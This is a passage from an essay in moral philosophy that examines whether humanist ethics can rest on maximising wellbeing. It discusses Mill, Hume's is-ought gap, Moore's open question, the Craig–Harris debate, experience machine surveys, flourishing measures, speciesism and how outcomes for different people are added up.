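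These readings clear Mill of elementary mistakes, but they make his argument depend mainly on morality's impartiality rather than on facts about what people desire. We can also be impartial without adding up everyone's happiness, for example by giving everyone an equal share or equal rights. The encyclopedia accepts that utilitarianism may not be the best way to understand impartiality.

The claim that people desire only happiness is harder to defend. A mother might push her son out of the path of a lorry, knowing that it will kill her. She wants him to live, and not for the pleasure of knowing that he is alive, which she will have no time to enjoy. Mill held that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are "two different modes of naming the same psychological fact". If he means that the prospect of pleasure always draws us, the mother looks like a counterexample. He may instead mean that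 whatever a person wants for its own sake counts as part of their happiness. Then no counterexample is possible, but "happiness" becomes a name for everything we want for its own sake, which might include truth and justice.

Mill's test therefore supports the weak reading of the wellbeing axiom, on which wellbeing always has some moral weight. Almost everyone wants happiness and still wants it after reflection. But some other things also seem worth having by the same test.

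### Hume's gap

Mill's critics also accuse him of moving illegitimately from what is the case to what ought to be. David Hume described this move in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he noticed that writers on morality start with ordinary statements about what is so and then suddenly say what people ought to do, without explaining the change. A 2011 review of Harris's book in The New York Review of Books gives the example of someone who passes from "a sibling is a close relative" to "one ought to be nice to one's siblings". The conclusion may be true, but it follows only if we add that people ought to be nice to their close relatives, which is another claim about what ought to be.

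Some philosophers think facts alone can establish what someone ought to do. In 1964 Searle argued that if Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars", he has made a promise, so he has put himself under an obligation, and so he ought to pay. The usual reply is that this relies on the unstated principle that people ought to keep their promises. If that principle is part of what "promise" means, then calling Jones's words a promise is already more than a neutral description.

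Harris thinks the divide between facts and values is largely an illusion. One of his reasons is that brain scans he and his colleagues carried out found similar patterns of activity when people accepted a factual statement and when they accepted an ethical one. The reviewer replies that if the same regions were active when people added and when they multiplied, nobody would conclude that addition and multiplication were the same. How two beliefs relate depends on their content, not on where the brain processes them.

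The argument from the worst possible misery doesn't cross Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", because one of its premises, that the misery is bad, is already a value claim. Russell Blackford observed in his *Book review* (2010) of *The Moral Landscape* that Harris builds an "ought" into the foundations. Harris agrees that he presupposes a value, and defends doing so with his comparison with science.

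Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" doesn't threaten a humanist who offers the wellbeing axiom as an axiom, because the gap rules out deriving it from neutral facts. The humanist still has to say why we should accept this value premise and not another, but a theist faces the same demand, since "God commands kindness" is also a statement of what is the case.

### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore used what philosophers call the open question argument against attempts to define "good" in terms of any natural property, such as pleasure. A person who knows that something is pleasant, and understands the words "pleasant" and "good", can still ask whether it is good, whereas anyone who asks whether a bachelor is unmarried doesn't understand the word "bachelor". Moore concluded that "good" doesn't mean "pleasant", and that the same test would defeat every other definition of this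 kind.

We can try it on wellbeing with an example from the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Sam Harris, the Naturalistic Fallacy, and the Slipperiness of "Well-Being"*. Blue will have a lifetime wellbeing of 10 and Red 5. You can give either 6 more units to Blue or 5 more to Red, with all else equal. Helping Blue produces more wellbeing, but someone who cares about equality can know this and still ask whether it would be better to help Red. That person may be wrong, but they have not misunderstood the word "better".

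Moore's argument works well against the claim that "good" and "wellbeing" mean the same thing. But Moore also drew a conclusion about what goodness is, and his critics have a strong reply to that. Two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do. So "Is wellbeing good?" might be an open question even if goodness and wellbeing are the same property.

In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons answered this reply with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. It builds on an older story by Hilary Putnam about a distant planet exactly like ours, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ rather than H2O. Its inhabitants call the liquid "water", but most philosophers think that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O. If a visitor from Earth says "this isn't water" and a local says "yes, it is", they are not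 really disagreeing, because they are talking about different substances.

Horgan and Timmons changed the story so that the two planets differ in their moral talk. Suppose people on Earth call acts "right" because the acts promote wellbeing, while people on the other planet call acts "right" because the acts respect certain rules, even when breaking those rules would do more good. If "right" worked like "water", it would name a different property on each planet. A visitor from Earth who thought it right to break a promise to save a life, and a local who thought it wrong, would then not be disagreeing. But they seem to disagree about what to do, and at most one of them can be correct.

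If that is how the case strikes us, "right" and "good" don't simply name whatever property happens to guide our use of them. A defender of the identity can answer that both planets use "good" for whatever is most worth bringing about, and that wellbeing is what is most worth bringing about. This explains how the planets can disagree. But it also loses most of the support that the comparison with water was meant to provide, because chemists found out what water is by experiment, and we couldn't find out what is most worth bringing about that way.

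The British philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that any such identity could hold. The Oxford Uehiro Centre reports that he thought normative properties, which concern what we ought to do, are "too different" from descriptive ones to be the same thing. Anyone who recognises an act as right must also recognise some sense in which we ought to do it, but someone could know that an act would produce the most pleasure without yet having a view about whether to do it.

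Humanists can avoid this dispute because they don't need to claim that rightness and wellbeing are identical. Rightness might depend entirely on wellbeing without being the same thing, just as, on one view of the mind, feeling tired depends on the state of your brain without being that state. The middle reading requires only this claim about grounding, which neither Moore's argument nor Parfit's rules out. But the Uehiro Centre notes that we would still need a reason to believe it, and that people who agree on all the facts about Red and Blue disagree about whom to help.

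The same essay warns that "wellbeing" can have two meanings. If it means whatever makes a life go better for the person living it, then it is close to true by definition that more wellbeing is better for that person, but we haven't learned what to aim at. If it means a balance of pleasure over pain, we have something to aim at, but the claim that more of it is better for a person no longer seems true by definition. An argument that uses one meaning in its premises and the other in its conclusion will seem much stronger than it is.

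### Craig's charge that Harris redefines "good"

At Notre Dame, Craig and Harris agreed that there are objective moral values, and both condemned the genital mutilation of girls as objectively wrong. They disagreed about the foundation of those values. Craig argued that if God exists, we have a sound foundation for objective values and duties, and that if God doesn't exist, we have none. He did not argue that God exists, and he dismissed Harris's attacks on hell and on the suffering that God permits as irrelevant.

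In his book, Harris proposes that we define "good" as whatever supports the wellbeing of conscious creatures, and concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether maximising wellbeing is good. Craig said that Harris had solved the problem of value by wordplay. On Harris's definition, Craig said, the question "Why is maximising wellbeing good?" becomes "Why does maximising wellbeing maximise wellbeing?", and Harris's answer is an empty tautology. Blackford, an atheist, had already raised much the same objection. He imagines telling Alice to maximise everyone's wellbeing because it is morally right. If "morally right" just means "maximises everyone's wellbeing", we have told her to maximise everyone's wellbeing because doing so will maximise everyone's wellbeing.

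Harris complained that half the lines Craig quoted from the book were other people's words. But in its opening pages, Harris himself writes that facts about conscious experience "exhaust what we can reasonably mean by terms like 'good' and 'evil'". This is a claim about meaning, and Craig's objection succeeds against it for the reason Moore gave.

In 2024 Harris was still defending his definition by comparing it with physics. Physicists define their subject as the study of matter and energy, he argued, and nobody thinks physics is in doubt because a creationist prefers another definition. Born's objection to the comparison with science applies here too, because defining physics leaves open what physicists will find, whereas Harris's definition excludes the deontologist's answer without refuting it.

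Craig's own distinction between what goodness rests on and what "good" means allows a better defence of Harris. Craig repeated that his claim was only about the first, and compared goodness to light, which is a certain range of the electromagnetic spectrum although the word "light" doesn't mean that. Harris can likewise claim that goodness rests on wellbeing without claiming that "good" means wellbeing. He would have to argue for that, just as Craig has to argue that goodness rests on God, but neither would merely be redefining "good".

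Craig also accused Harris of relying on non-moral senses of "good". We talk of a good chess move, a good route to East Lansing and a good way to get yourself killed without making a moral judgement. Craig thought Harris's contrast between a good life and a bad life was non-moral in the same way, because it contrasts a pleasant life with a miserable one rather than a virtuous life with an evil one.

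### Craig's identity argument

Craig then offered what he called a "knock-down argument". It has five steps:

1. Harris claims that goodness and the flourishing of conscious creatures are one and the same property.
2. If two things are identical, they are identical in every possible world. Nothing could exist without being itself.
3. There is a possible world in which evil people are as happy as good people, so that the peaks of wellbeing belong to both alike.
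4. In that world, wellbeing and moral goodness come apart.
5. So they are not identical in the actual world either.

Craig drew on Harris's own book for the possible world of happy evildoers. He reports that Harris admits near the end that if rapists, liars and thieves could be just as happy as good people, his moral landscape would no longer be a moral landscape. Earlier in the book, Harris says that about three million Americans are psychopaths, and Craig added that such people enjoy inflicting pain. Harris didn't answer the argument in the debate. He used his next speech to attack Christianity, and later remarked that Craig tended to summarise opponents' points differently from how they had made them.

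Most philosophers accept Craig's claim that an identity between properties must hold in every possible world. His claim that evil people could occupy the peaks is easier to question, because being able to imagine something doesn't prove it possible. People once found it easy to imagine water that wasn't H2O. But Harris can't easily make this objection, since he thinks wellbeing depends on states of the brain, and nothing obvious seems to rule out a brain that got deep and lasting satisfaction from cruelty.

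A bigger problem is that the argument leaves unclear whose wellbeing is at its peak. If a torturer is happy while his victims suffer, wellbeing in that world as a whole is far below what it could be, so Harris can still call the world bad. Craig needs a world where everyone is flourishing and some people are still evil. One example would be a town of would-be poisoners whose poisons always turn out, by luck, to be vitamins. The poisoners are delighted because they believe they have killed someone, and everyone else wakes up healthier, so nobody could be better off even though the poisoners are wicked.

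The example refutes the claim that moral goodness is the same thing as wellbeing. A person's moral goodness depends partly on what they intend, so a contented poisoner is still a bad person. If Harris meant that wellbeing is the same as moral goodness in this sense, Craig was right.

But the wellbeing axiom doesn't include that claim. The axiom is that wellbeing is what is worth promoting, which is a judgement about outcomes, not character. A hospital manager could believe that health is the only thing a hospital should promote without believing that the healthiest patients are the most virtuous. Similarly, a humanist can call the poisoners wicked and add that the reason to discourage people from becoming poisoners is that poison usually kills. The identity argument, as Craig stated it, does not count against this position.

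Someone could revise the argument so that it does. In 1930 the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross asked his readers to compare two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other of vicious ones. He thought the virtuous world was plainly better. If he was right, something besides wellbeing makes a world good, and the middle reading is false.

Warren gives a similar case, an afterlife in which history's worst tyrants live like comfortable middle-class Americans. You could press a button that makes things slightly worse for each of them, so that a mouse bites Hitler's toe and Stalin's internet keeps failing. Pressing it would lower wellbeing and benefit nobody. Even people who wouldn't press it may feel a little tempted, and Warren thinks this shows that we can call a change bad for someone without having decided whether it is morally bad.

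These cases count against the middle reading but don't disprove it. Its defenders can reply that we dislike Ross's vicious world because vicious people nearly always cause misery, and that this reaction persists even when we are told that in this world they don't. They can explain the urge to punish Hitler in the same way. Harris went further in 2024, writing that if some peaks of wellbeing struck us as morally objectionable, that would be "a problem with our moral cognition". He may be right, but his own case begins with the moral intuition that the worst possible misery is bad. That intuition is far more certain than Ross's, but since Harris relies on an intuition himself, he can't dismiss others just because they conflict with his theory.

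Warren compares two cases about justice that show the difference between the weak and middle readings. In the first, Harris asks us to suppose that we have built a perfectly just society, and then learn from an all-knowing being that a few of our fair choices will cause needless misery to millions, while slightly less fair ones would have caused none. He doubts that we could be indifferent to this, and surely we couldn't. In Warren's reversal, everyone is fairly well off, and we can raise total happiness a little by rewarding wrongdoers and ignoring legitimate grievances. Few of us would be indifferent to doing this either.

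Harris's case shows that misery matters even when it results from fair choices, and almost none of his critics would deny that. Craig told the Notre Dame audience that the flourishing of conscious creatures is good, other things being equal. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books called this flourishing a sensible goal for ethics. The weak reading therefore has about as much support as any moral claim can have, and a humanist can confidently state it to a religious critic.

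The middle reading is right only if the same is true of Warren's case, and our reluctance to reward wrongdoers rests wholly on the harm that injustice tends to do later. Harris thinks the burden is on his opponents to find an act that is obviously right or wrong for reasons beyond its effects on conscious beings. They have offered candidates, and a defender of the middle reading has to explain each of them away.

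## What wellbeing is, and whose counts

Anyone who thinks that only wellbeing matters in itself has to say what wellbeing is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted the answers into three groups, which most philosophers still use.

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than pain, where "pleasure" covers every experience that feels good, from a hot bath to finishing a novel. Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want. Objective list theorists think certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better for the person living it, even if that person neither wants nor enjoys them. In the PhilPapers survey, objective list theories were the most popular of the three and hedonism was the least popular.

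Suppose Marta spends thirty years compiling the first dictionary of a dying language. She wants to finish it more than she wants anything else. The work pays badly, she sleeps poorly, and she loses touch with most of her friends. She finishes it but dies believing nobody will print it. A year later a university press publishes it, and the last speakers of the language start using it to teach their grandchildren. At thirty, Marta could have run a café with her brother instead. She would have been cheerful and seen friends every day, and after a year or two she would have stopped thinking about the dictionary.

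A hedonist will say that the café would have been much better for Marta, and that the publication did nothing for her, since she never knew about it. A desire theorist will probably prefer the life she had, because she did what she most wanted to do. On the simplest desire theory, the publication even benefited her after her death. List theorists have to weigh knowledge and achievement against friendship and health, and they could disagree about the weights.

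The desire theorist also has to decide which desires count. At the café, Marta would have lost her old ambition and got most of what she wanted afterwards. In an example from Parfit, a stranger on a train tells you about her illness and you hope that she recovers. Years later she does, but you never hear of it. The simplest desire theory implies that your life has just gone better, which is hard to believe. Desire theorists therefore usually count only desires about one's own life, or only those that a well-informed person would have. List theorists avoid these problems, but they need to explain why each item belongs on their list, and how something can be good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it.

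A friend who accepts the wellbeing axiom must choose between these theories to advise Marta at thirty. A thin notion of wellbeing, such as pleasure, doesn't presuppose any moral views, but it leaves out things that people value. A rich notion can include those things, but if it also includes justice or virtue, it includes the morality that the axiom was supposed to explain.

### Would you plug in?

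The best-known objection to a thin notion of wellbeing comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes a 1989 version in which Nozick removed some distractions. You wouldn't remember connecting, and everyone else could have a machine too, so nobody would need you to stay. Nozick asked whether you would connect for the rest of your life.

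He expected most people to refuse, partly because we care about what we are like as well as what we experience. He called a person floating in the tank "an indeterminate blob", because there is no answer to whether that person is brave or kind. *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism* discusses this passage in connection with objective list theories.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the objection counts equally against any theory, hedonist or not, on which only a person's mental states can make their life better or worse. Harris holds such a theory, although he values many kinds of experience besides pleasure.

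Philosophers long treated the machine as a decisive refutation, usually without checking how other people would choose. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the story by asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and to say whether they wanted to leave. Some were told nothing about their real lives, some that they were really in a maximum security prison, and some that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

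In the reversed story, the temptation to stay put favours the machine instead of reality. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove that temptation. Some of his first-year students answered Nozick's original question. Others advised a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. Boris must now choose permanently between the machine and reality. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, surveyed American adults online using a cleaner version of Nozick's question, and told a second group that all their family and friends had already accepted machines of their own. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reused the Boris story but made his two possible lives equally long and equally happy.

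The table gives the share who chose reality in each case. The percentages for de Brigard's versions are as reported in The Chronicle of Higher Education.

| Study | Choice | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, student survey | Nozick's original question | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for an undescribed real life | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for prison | 24 | 13% |
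| De Brigard | Leave the machine for wealth in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, student survey | Boris, happier in the machine | 77 | about 45% |
| Weijers, online survey | Cleaner version of Nozick's question | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers, online survey | The same, with family and friends in machines | 101 | 32% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 90% |

De Brigard concluded that people tend to prefer the situation they are already in, which psychologists call status quo bias. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, gives the same explanation and adds that people avoid risk. His groups were so small that the difference between 54% and 50% is a single student. The prison result is also easy to explain without bias, because somebody who values reality can still think it isn't worth going to prison for.

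Weijers's results suggest that several factors affect whether people choose the machine. He changed Nozick's question into Boris's in three steps. Rewording the story to remove distractions raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself raised it by another 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality raised it by 12 more. The rewording matters because about a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that his story rules out, such as that it might break down. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr that the encyclopedia describes, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality made mistakes of this general kind, compared with 39% of other people.

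Some apparent attachment to reality is also attachment to particular people. When asked to imagine that family and friends had already gone into machines, 68% of respondents thought they should accept one too, up from 42%. *Nozick’s experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) compared the machine with a pill that gives similar pleasure without replacing the world around you. According to the encyclopedia, 29% accepted the machine and 53% the pill. This suggests that many people dislike being cut off from the world more than they dislike artificial pleasure.

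Rowland's study is the most direct test of whether pleasure is the only thing people value. In Weijers's version, Boris would be far happier in the experience machine, so people could recommend it and still think reality matters. Rowland made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of the 81 people chose the real one. Of the other eight, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

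According to the encyclopedia, Rowland undermined his study by giving people no way to say that the two lives were equally good. This is certainly a weakness, but he also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Besides, if they had been hedonists forced to pick, they would have split about evenly between the two boxes. Hedonists have a better reply, which is that people can choose the real life without giving up any pleasure. Someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should therefore still choose it, in case they are wrong.

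Together, the surveys weaken Nozick's objection to hedonism without removing it. The refusals he predicted come partly from bias and from distrust of the machine. But most people also seem to think that something besides pleasure makes a life better, though many would give it up for enough pleasure. Hedonists can answer that most people are wrong about this, since a survey can't settle what is good. Anyone who relies on Mill's proof can't give that answer, because Mill takes what people desire as the evidence of what is desirable.

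Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experience you wanted, is a bigger problem for the axiom that we should maximise wellbeing than for hedonism alone. Nozick asked whether you would choose to connect. But if pleasure is the whole of wellbeing, and the machines needed no one to run them, the axiom would give us a duty to connect everybody, including people who would refuse.

### When wellbeing includes morality

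Mill tried to improve hedonism without abandoning it. He held that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that people who know both will prefer the higher ones, so it is "better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied". This might allow him to praise Marta's dictionary. But if an hour with the dictionary is worth more than an equally enjoyable hour at the café, something other than the amount of enjoyment must explain the difference, and Mill needs to say what it is.

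Adding more goods to the list can make the reasoning circular. Suppose a student cheats in an exam. Nobody finds out, nobody loses a place because of it, and she never feels guilty. Many people think she has still done wrong. A humanist can try to explain this by including honesty in wellbeing, so that cheating makes the student's own life worse. But then we count her dishonesty as a loss because we already disapprove of it, so the axiom no longer explains why cheating is wrong.

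Desire theories seem to avoid the problem only if they count every desire, whatever it is for. Living honestly is then good for people who want to live honestly, but seeing their neighbours humiliated is also good for people who want that. The economist John Harsanyi, who defended a utilitarianism of satisfied preferences, excluded sadism, envy and malice from the calculation. Most of us would want to do the same, but our reason would be that these desires are morally bad.

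A list could avoid both sides of the dilemma by containing only goods that we can recognise without making a moral judgement, such as enjoyment, knowledge, achievement and close friendship. We can tell that Marta knows a lot about verbs, or that she has few friends, without first deciding what is just. We could then derive moral conclusions from wellbeing without arguing in a circle.

This is probably the best option for a defender of the axiom, but it has drawbacks. Each item on the list is a separate claim about what is good, and so is each judgement about how much weight one item has against another. The axiom then contains several basic principles in a single sentence, and loses much of the simplicity that made it attractive. It still can't account for the student who cheats, so its defender has to say that the student did nothing wrong, or that cheating is wrong only because it usually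 does harm.

### Harris's replies

In his Notre Dame debate with Craig, Harris expected the complaint that he hadn't defined wellbeing, and compared it to physical health, which is also hard to define. A healthy person could once expect to live to about forty, and life expectancy has since doubled. There may be no answer to how fast a healthy person should be able to run. But the difference between a healthy person and a dead one is still clear, Harris argued, and nobody dismisses medicine because a patient might claim to enjoy vomiting.

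In *Facts & Values*, Harris gives a similar reply to a physicist who said he didn't know what a unit of wellbeing was. There is no unit of sadness or boredom either, but some people really are sadder or more bored than others.

Harris is right that a concept can have blurred edges and still be useful. But hedonists and list theorists would disagree about which life was better for Marta even if each of their theories were perfectly precise, so the vagueness of "wellbeing" isn't the cause of their disagreement. Medicine has similar cases. One treatment might give a cancer patient two extra years in pain, and another one comfortable year. Doctors ask the patient what she cares about, because looking more closely at the meaning of "health" wouldn't settle the choice. The comparison with health therefore supports the claim that some lives are clearly better than others. That is all Harris needs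 against a relativist, but a maximiser also has to compare the lives in between.

Harris intends his own notion of wellbeing to be "capacious enough to absorb everything we can, in fact, care about". But he also restricts it to changes in conscious experience, which makes it narrower than it sounds. For example, he notes that capuchin monkeys happily eat cucumber until they see another monkey getting grapes, and suggests that they simply don't like how unfair treatment feels. He thinks our own concern for fairness is likewise a concern about its effects on people's experience.

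The encyclopedia describes a case by the philosopher Shelly Kagan that tests this restriction. A businessman is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all pretending for their own gain. He never finds out, and his life feels exactly as it would if their affection were real. Most of us think that his life has gone badly wrong in one of the ways we care about most. Harris can say that such deception usually comes out or corrupts the deceivers, but if we stipulate that neither happens, he has to say that the businessman has lost nothing. If Harris instead counts being loved as part of wellbeing, he gives up the restriction to experience.

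Harris's imagined utopia, in which scientists alter everyone's preferences so that people can enjoy a flourishing civilisation, has the same difficulty. He describes it as creative, interesting and full of love, and says we will have "wisely avoided all the boring utopias". These features make it attractive, and they could all come from an objective list. If he had described a population in permanent mild bliss, far fewer readers would think it contained everything worth caring about.

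The altered people's approval doesn't settle what wellbeing is either, because people could approve of opposite changes. If scientists made Marta love the café at thirty, and made a contented café owner long to write dictionaries, both women would be glad of the change.

### Measuring flourishing

Researchers who measure wellbeing have to decide what to include, and the largest recent attempt shows how much depends on that decision. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from 202,898 people in 22 countries, counting Hong Kong separately. The polling company Gallup collected the answers, mostly in 2023, from samples designed to represent each country's adults. The study is meant to survey the same people every year for five years.

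The study's definition of flourishing is very rich: "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good", including the person's community and surroundings. The index itself is more modest. It averages the answers to twelve questions, each on a scale from 0 to 10, with two questions for each of six areas:

- **Happiness:** satisfaction with life as a whole, and how happy the person usually feels.
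- **Health:** physical health and mental health, as the person rates them.
- **Meaning:** whether what they do seems worthwhile, and whether they understand their purpose in life.
- **Character:** whether they always act to promote good, and whether they can give up some happiness now for more later.
- **Relationships:** whether they are content with their friendships and relationships, and whether these are as satisfying as they would like.
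- **Financial security:** how often they worry about living expenses, and about safety, food or housing.

VanderWeele and colleagues take no position on whether financial security is part of wellbeing or only a cause of it, so they calculated each country's average with and without it. The table shows some of the results, with each country's rank among the 22 in brackets.

| Country | Without financial security | With financial security |
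|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.47 (1st) | 8.10 (1st) |
| Mexico | 8.19 (2nd) | 7.64 (4th) |
| Israel | 8.00 (4th) | 7.87 (2nd) |
| Brazil | 7.63 (9th) | 7.02 (15th) |
| India | 7.43 (12th) | 6.87 (19th) |
| United States | 7.18 (15th) | 7.11 (12th) |
| Sweden | 7.04 (18th) | 7.10 (13th) |
| United Kingdom | 6.88 (20th) | 6.79 (20th) |
| Japan | 5.93 (22nd) | 5.89 (22nd) |

India ranks above Sweden if we leave money out and below it if we include it. Only the measure differs between the two columns, not life in either country. The top and bottom rankings are more stable, as Harris would expect.

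The researchers warn against treating the order as a ranking. People in different countries may understand a question differently or use the 0 to 10 scale differently, and translation and the time of year can also affect answers. They don't think these differences fully explain Japan's low scores, since the same pattern appears in questions with only two possible answers. Later comparisons between countries will need particular care, because the share of participants who answered again in the second round varied widely. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was 62% overall, 84% in the United States and only 24% in Hong Kong.

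Asking one general question instead of twelve doesn't avoid the choice. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by asking people to place themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best, and Finland came first in 2026 for the ninth year running. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) compares the ladder with a question about how satisfied people are with life. In all 22 countries, satisfaction answers correlated more closely with the rest of the flourishing index. Earlier research had found that the ladder makes people think mainly about money and status. Padgett and colleagues expect switching questions to change the world rankings considerably, and say it might draw attention away from Scandinavia and towards countries such as Indonesia and the Philippines.

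The questions about character raise the problem of the rich notion again. A person who agrees with "I always act to promote good in all circumstances" gets a higher flourishing score. But respondents have to decide for themselves what promoting good consists in, and a complacent bigot might agree more readily than a conscientious nurse. This does little harm in a survey meant to find out which things tend to occur together. It would be a serious problem for someone who wanted to define right action as whatever raises the score.

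Across the 22 countries, people who attended religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67, and people who never attended averaged 6.86. These averages can't show that attendance causes flourishing, although VanderWeele and colleagues think other studies point that way. If it does, a humanist who accepts the axiom has a reason to encourage people to attend, even while thinking what they hear there is false. Many humanists would object that it matters whether our beliefs are true, not only whether they make us happy, which is much the same reason people give for refusing Nozick's machine.

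### Why only humans?

Anyone who accepts the axiom that we should maximise human wellbeing must also justify limiting it to humans. At Notre Dame, Craig argued that if there is no God, it is hard to see why human wellbeing should be objectively good any more than "insect well-being or rat well-being or hyena well-being". He said that on an atheist's view, humans are accidental products of evolution on a tiny planet, and that to think we are special would be speciesism, which he defined as "an unjustified bias in favor of one's own species".

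Craig's question is a fair one for anyone who accepts the axiom as it stands, but Harris was the wrong target because he counts the wellbeing of all conscious creatures. Craig also conflates the claim that an atheist has no reason to favour humans over rats with the claim that an atheist has no reason to think anyone's wellbeing is good. The second doesn't follow from the first, since human and animal suffering might both be bad.

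The Australian philosopher Peter Singer has drawn that conclusion since *Animal Liberation* (1975), which made the word "speciesism" widely known. Singer starts from the principle that we should give equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. A mouse has an interest in not being kicked along the road, because it will suffer, while a stone has no interests, because nothing we do to it can affect its welfare. Singer thinks that if the mouse's pain is as bad as a person's, ignoring it because the mouse isn't human is like ignoring someone's pain because of their race or sex.

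The usual reply is that humans can reason, talk and make moral choices. Singer answers that newborn babies and some people with severe brain damage can't do these things. We exclude them if we count only those who can reason, but if we count everyone who can feel pain, we include mice as well. There seems to be no ability that all humans have and all other animals lack.

Singer accepts that we can treat different animals, including humans, in different ways. A dog has no use for a vote, and a slap that would hurt a baby may barely bother a horse. He also thinks it can be worse to kill a being that has plans for its future. These differences depend on what an individual can lose, and species matters only as a rough guide to that.

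The British philosopher Bernard Williams, an atheist, gave probably the best defence of favouring humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006 after his death. He agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, but thought this was no reason for embarrassment, because nothing is important or unimportant to the universe. We can only ask what matters from some point of view, and ours is a human one. When we help someone because "it's a human being", we give a reason that we use openly and constantly, without first checking whether the person can reason. Williams thought this made favouring humans unlike racism, since racists usually feel the need to claim something more about the people they despise than their race.

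He also imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who study our history, decide that humans will never reform, and conclude that this part of the universe won't improve until we are gone. If some humans were convinced by the aliens' arguments and wanted to help them, Williams thought the right question to ask those humans would be "Which side are you on?"

Few of us would help the aliens, but a feeling of loyalty can't be enough to justify what we do out of it, because people also ask "Which side are you on?" to shame those who won't join in persecuting a minority. Williams's argument also supports less than the axiom claims. If we may favour our own species, as parents may favour their own children, it doesn't follow that other animals count for nothing. Williams himself thought that how we should treat animals was a real moral question that humans have to answer.

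His argument is also awkward to use in defence of the axiom. The axiom requires us to count the wellbeing of a stranger on the other side of the world as fully as our own child's, which is hard to reconcile with saying that loyalty to our own kind justifies ignoring a dog's pain. Anyone who does accept loyalty as a basic reason will probably want to apply it to family and friends too, and then human wellbeing is no longer the only thing that matters.

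### From "human" to "sentient"

The word "human" may appeal partly because people confuse the idea that humans are the source of ethics with the idea that only humans count. As far as we know, only humans can work out moral principles and argue about them. But they can still recognise duties to animals that will never understand those duties, just as a parliament of adults can pass laws to protect children, who can't vote. In its 2022 declaration, Humanists International accepts the first idea, finding no need for a source of morality outside humanity, but rejects the second by extending a duty of care to all sentient beings.

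The simplest repair is therefore to say that we ought to maximise the wellbeing of sentient creatures, which is more or less what Bentham, Mill and Harris believed. This change answers Craig's charge of bias and makes the axiom less arbitrary. If wellbeing depends on experience, a creature that can't feel anything has no wellbeing to promote, so the boundary follows from the idea of wellbeing and doesn't need a separate defence.

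Craig remarked that science can tell us what helps corn or bacteria to flourish, and asked in effect why human flourishing should be any different. A hedonist can easily answer that nothing feels good or bad to corn. An objective list theorist needs to say more, because if flourishing means developing well as the kind of thing one is, corn can do that too, and it isn't obvious why feeling should be required.

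The change also makes the axiom far more demanding. Humans kill tens of billions of chickens for food every year, many of them after short and painful lives. If their suffering counts as much as similar human suffering, ending factory farming might do more good than most causes that humanist organisations campaign for. There are even more wild animals, and nobody knows how many insects can feel anything. A humanist might accept all this, but it would be strange to still call the result an ethics of human flourishing, because the interests of enough hens could outweigh those of humans.

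Extending the axiom to animals also gives its defender a reason to choose a thin notion of wellbeing. Both hens and humans can feel pleasure and pain, whereas list theorists included knowledge, achievement and a sense of purpose with humans in mind. They can reply that the same list applies to every species and that hens score zero for knowledge. But by that standard even the most contented hen has a poor life, and a happy newborn baby also has a poor life for now.

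## Why maximise, and how lives are added up

Almost everyone agrees that universal, unending agony would be bad. In the judge's report that Harris published after his essay contest, Russell Blackford asked whether agreeing to this commits anyone to maximising the total, or perhaps average, wellbeing of all conscious creatures. He also doubted that this agreement would give us an uncontroversial ranking of all the other possible situations, many of which have some merit.

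A small example shows why this is a serious problem. Suppose Ann and Bob are the only people in the world, and we can measure how well their lives go on a single scale, with 0 as the worst possible life. There are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Total | Worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

W is Harris's worst possible misery for everyone. Someone who cares about the total ranks A first, and someone who cares most about whoever is worse off ranks B first. Both think every other outcome is better than W, which is all Harris asks his audience to assume, but they still disagree about A and B. They already agree on how well each life goes, so more facts about Ann's and Bob's brains wouldn't settle the disagreement.

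Harris replied to Blackford that his own view doesn't need a duty to maximise. But the disagreement over A and B is about which outcome is better, so it would remain even if nobody had any duties. Harris also calls the wellbeing of the whole group "the only global standard" for judging outcomes. That could mean the group's total wellbeing, its average wellbeing or the wellbeing of its worst-off member, and he needs a reason to pick one.

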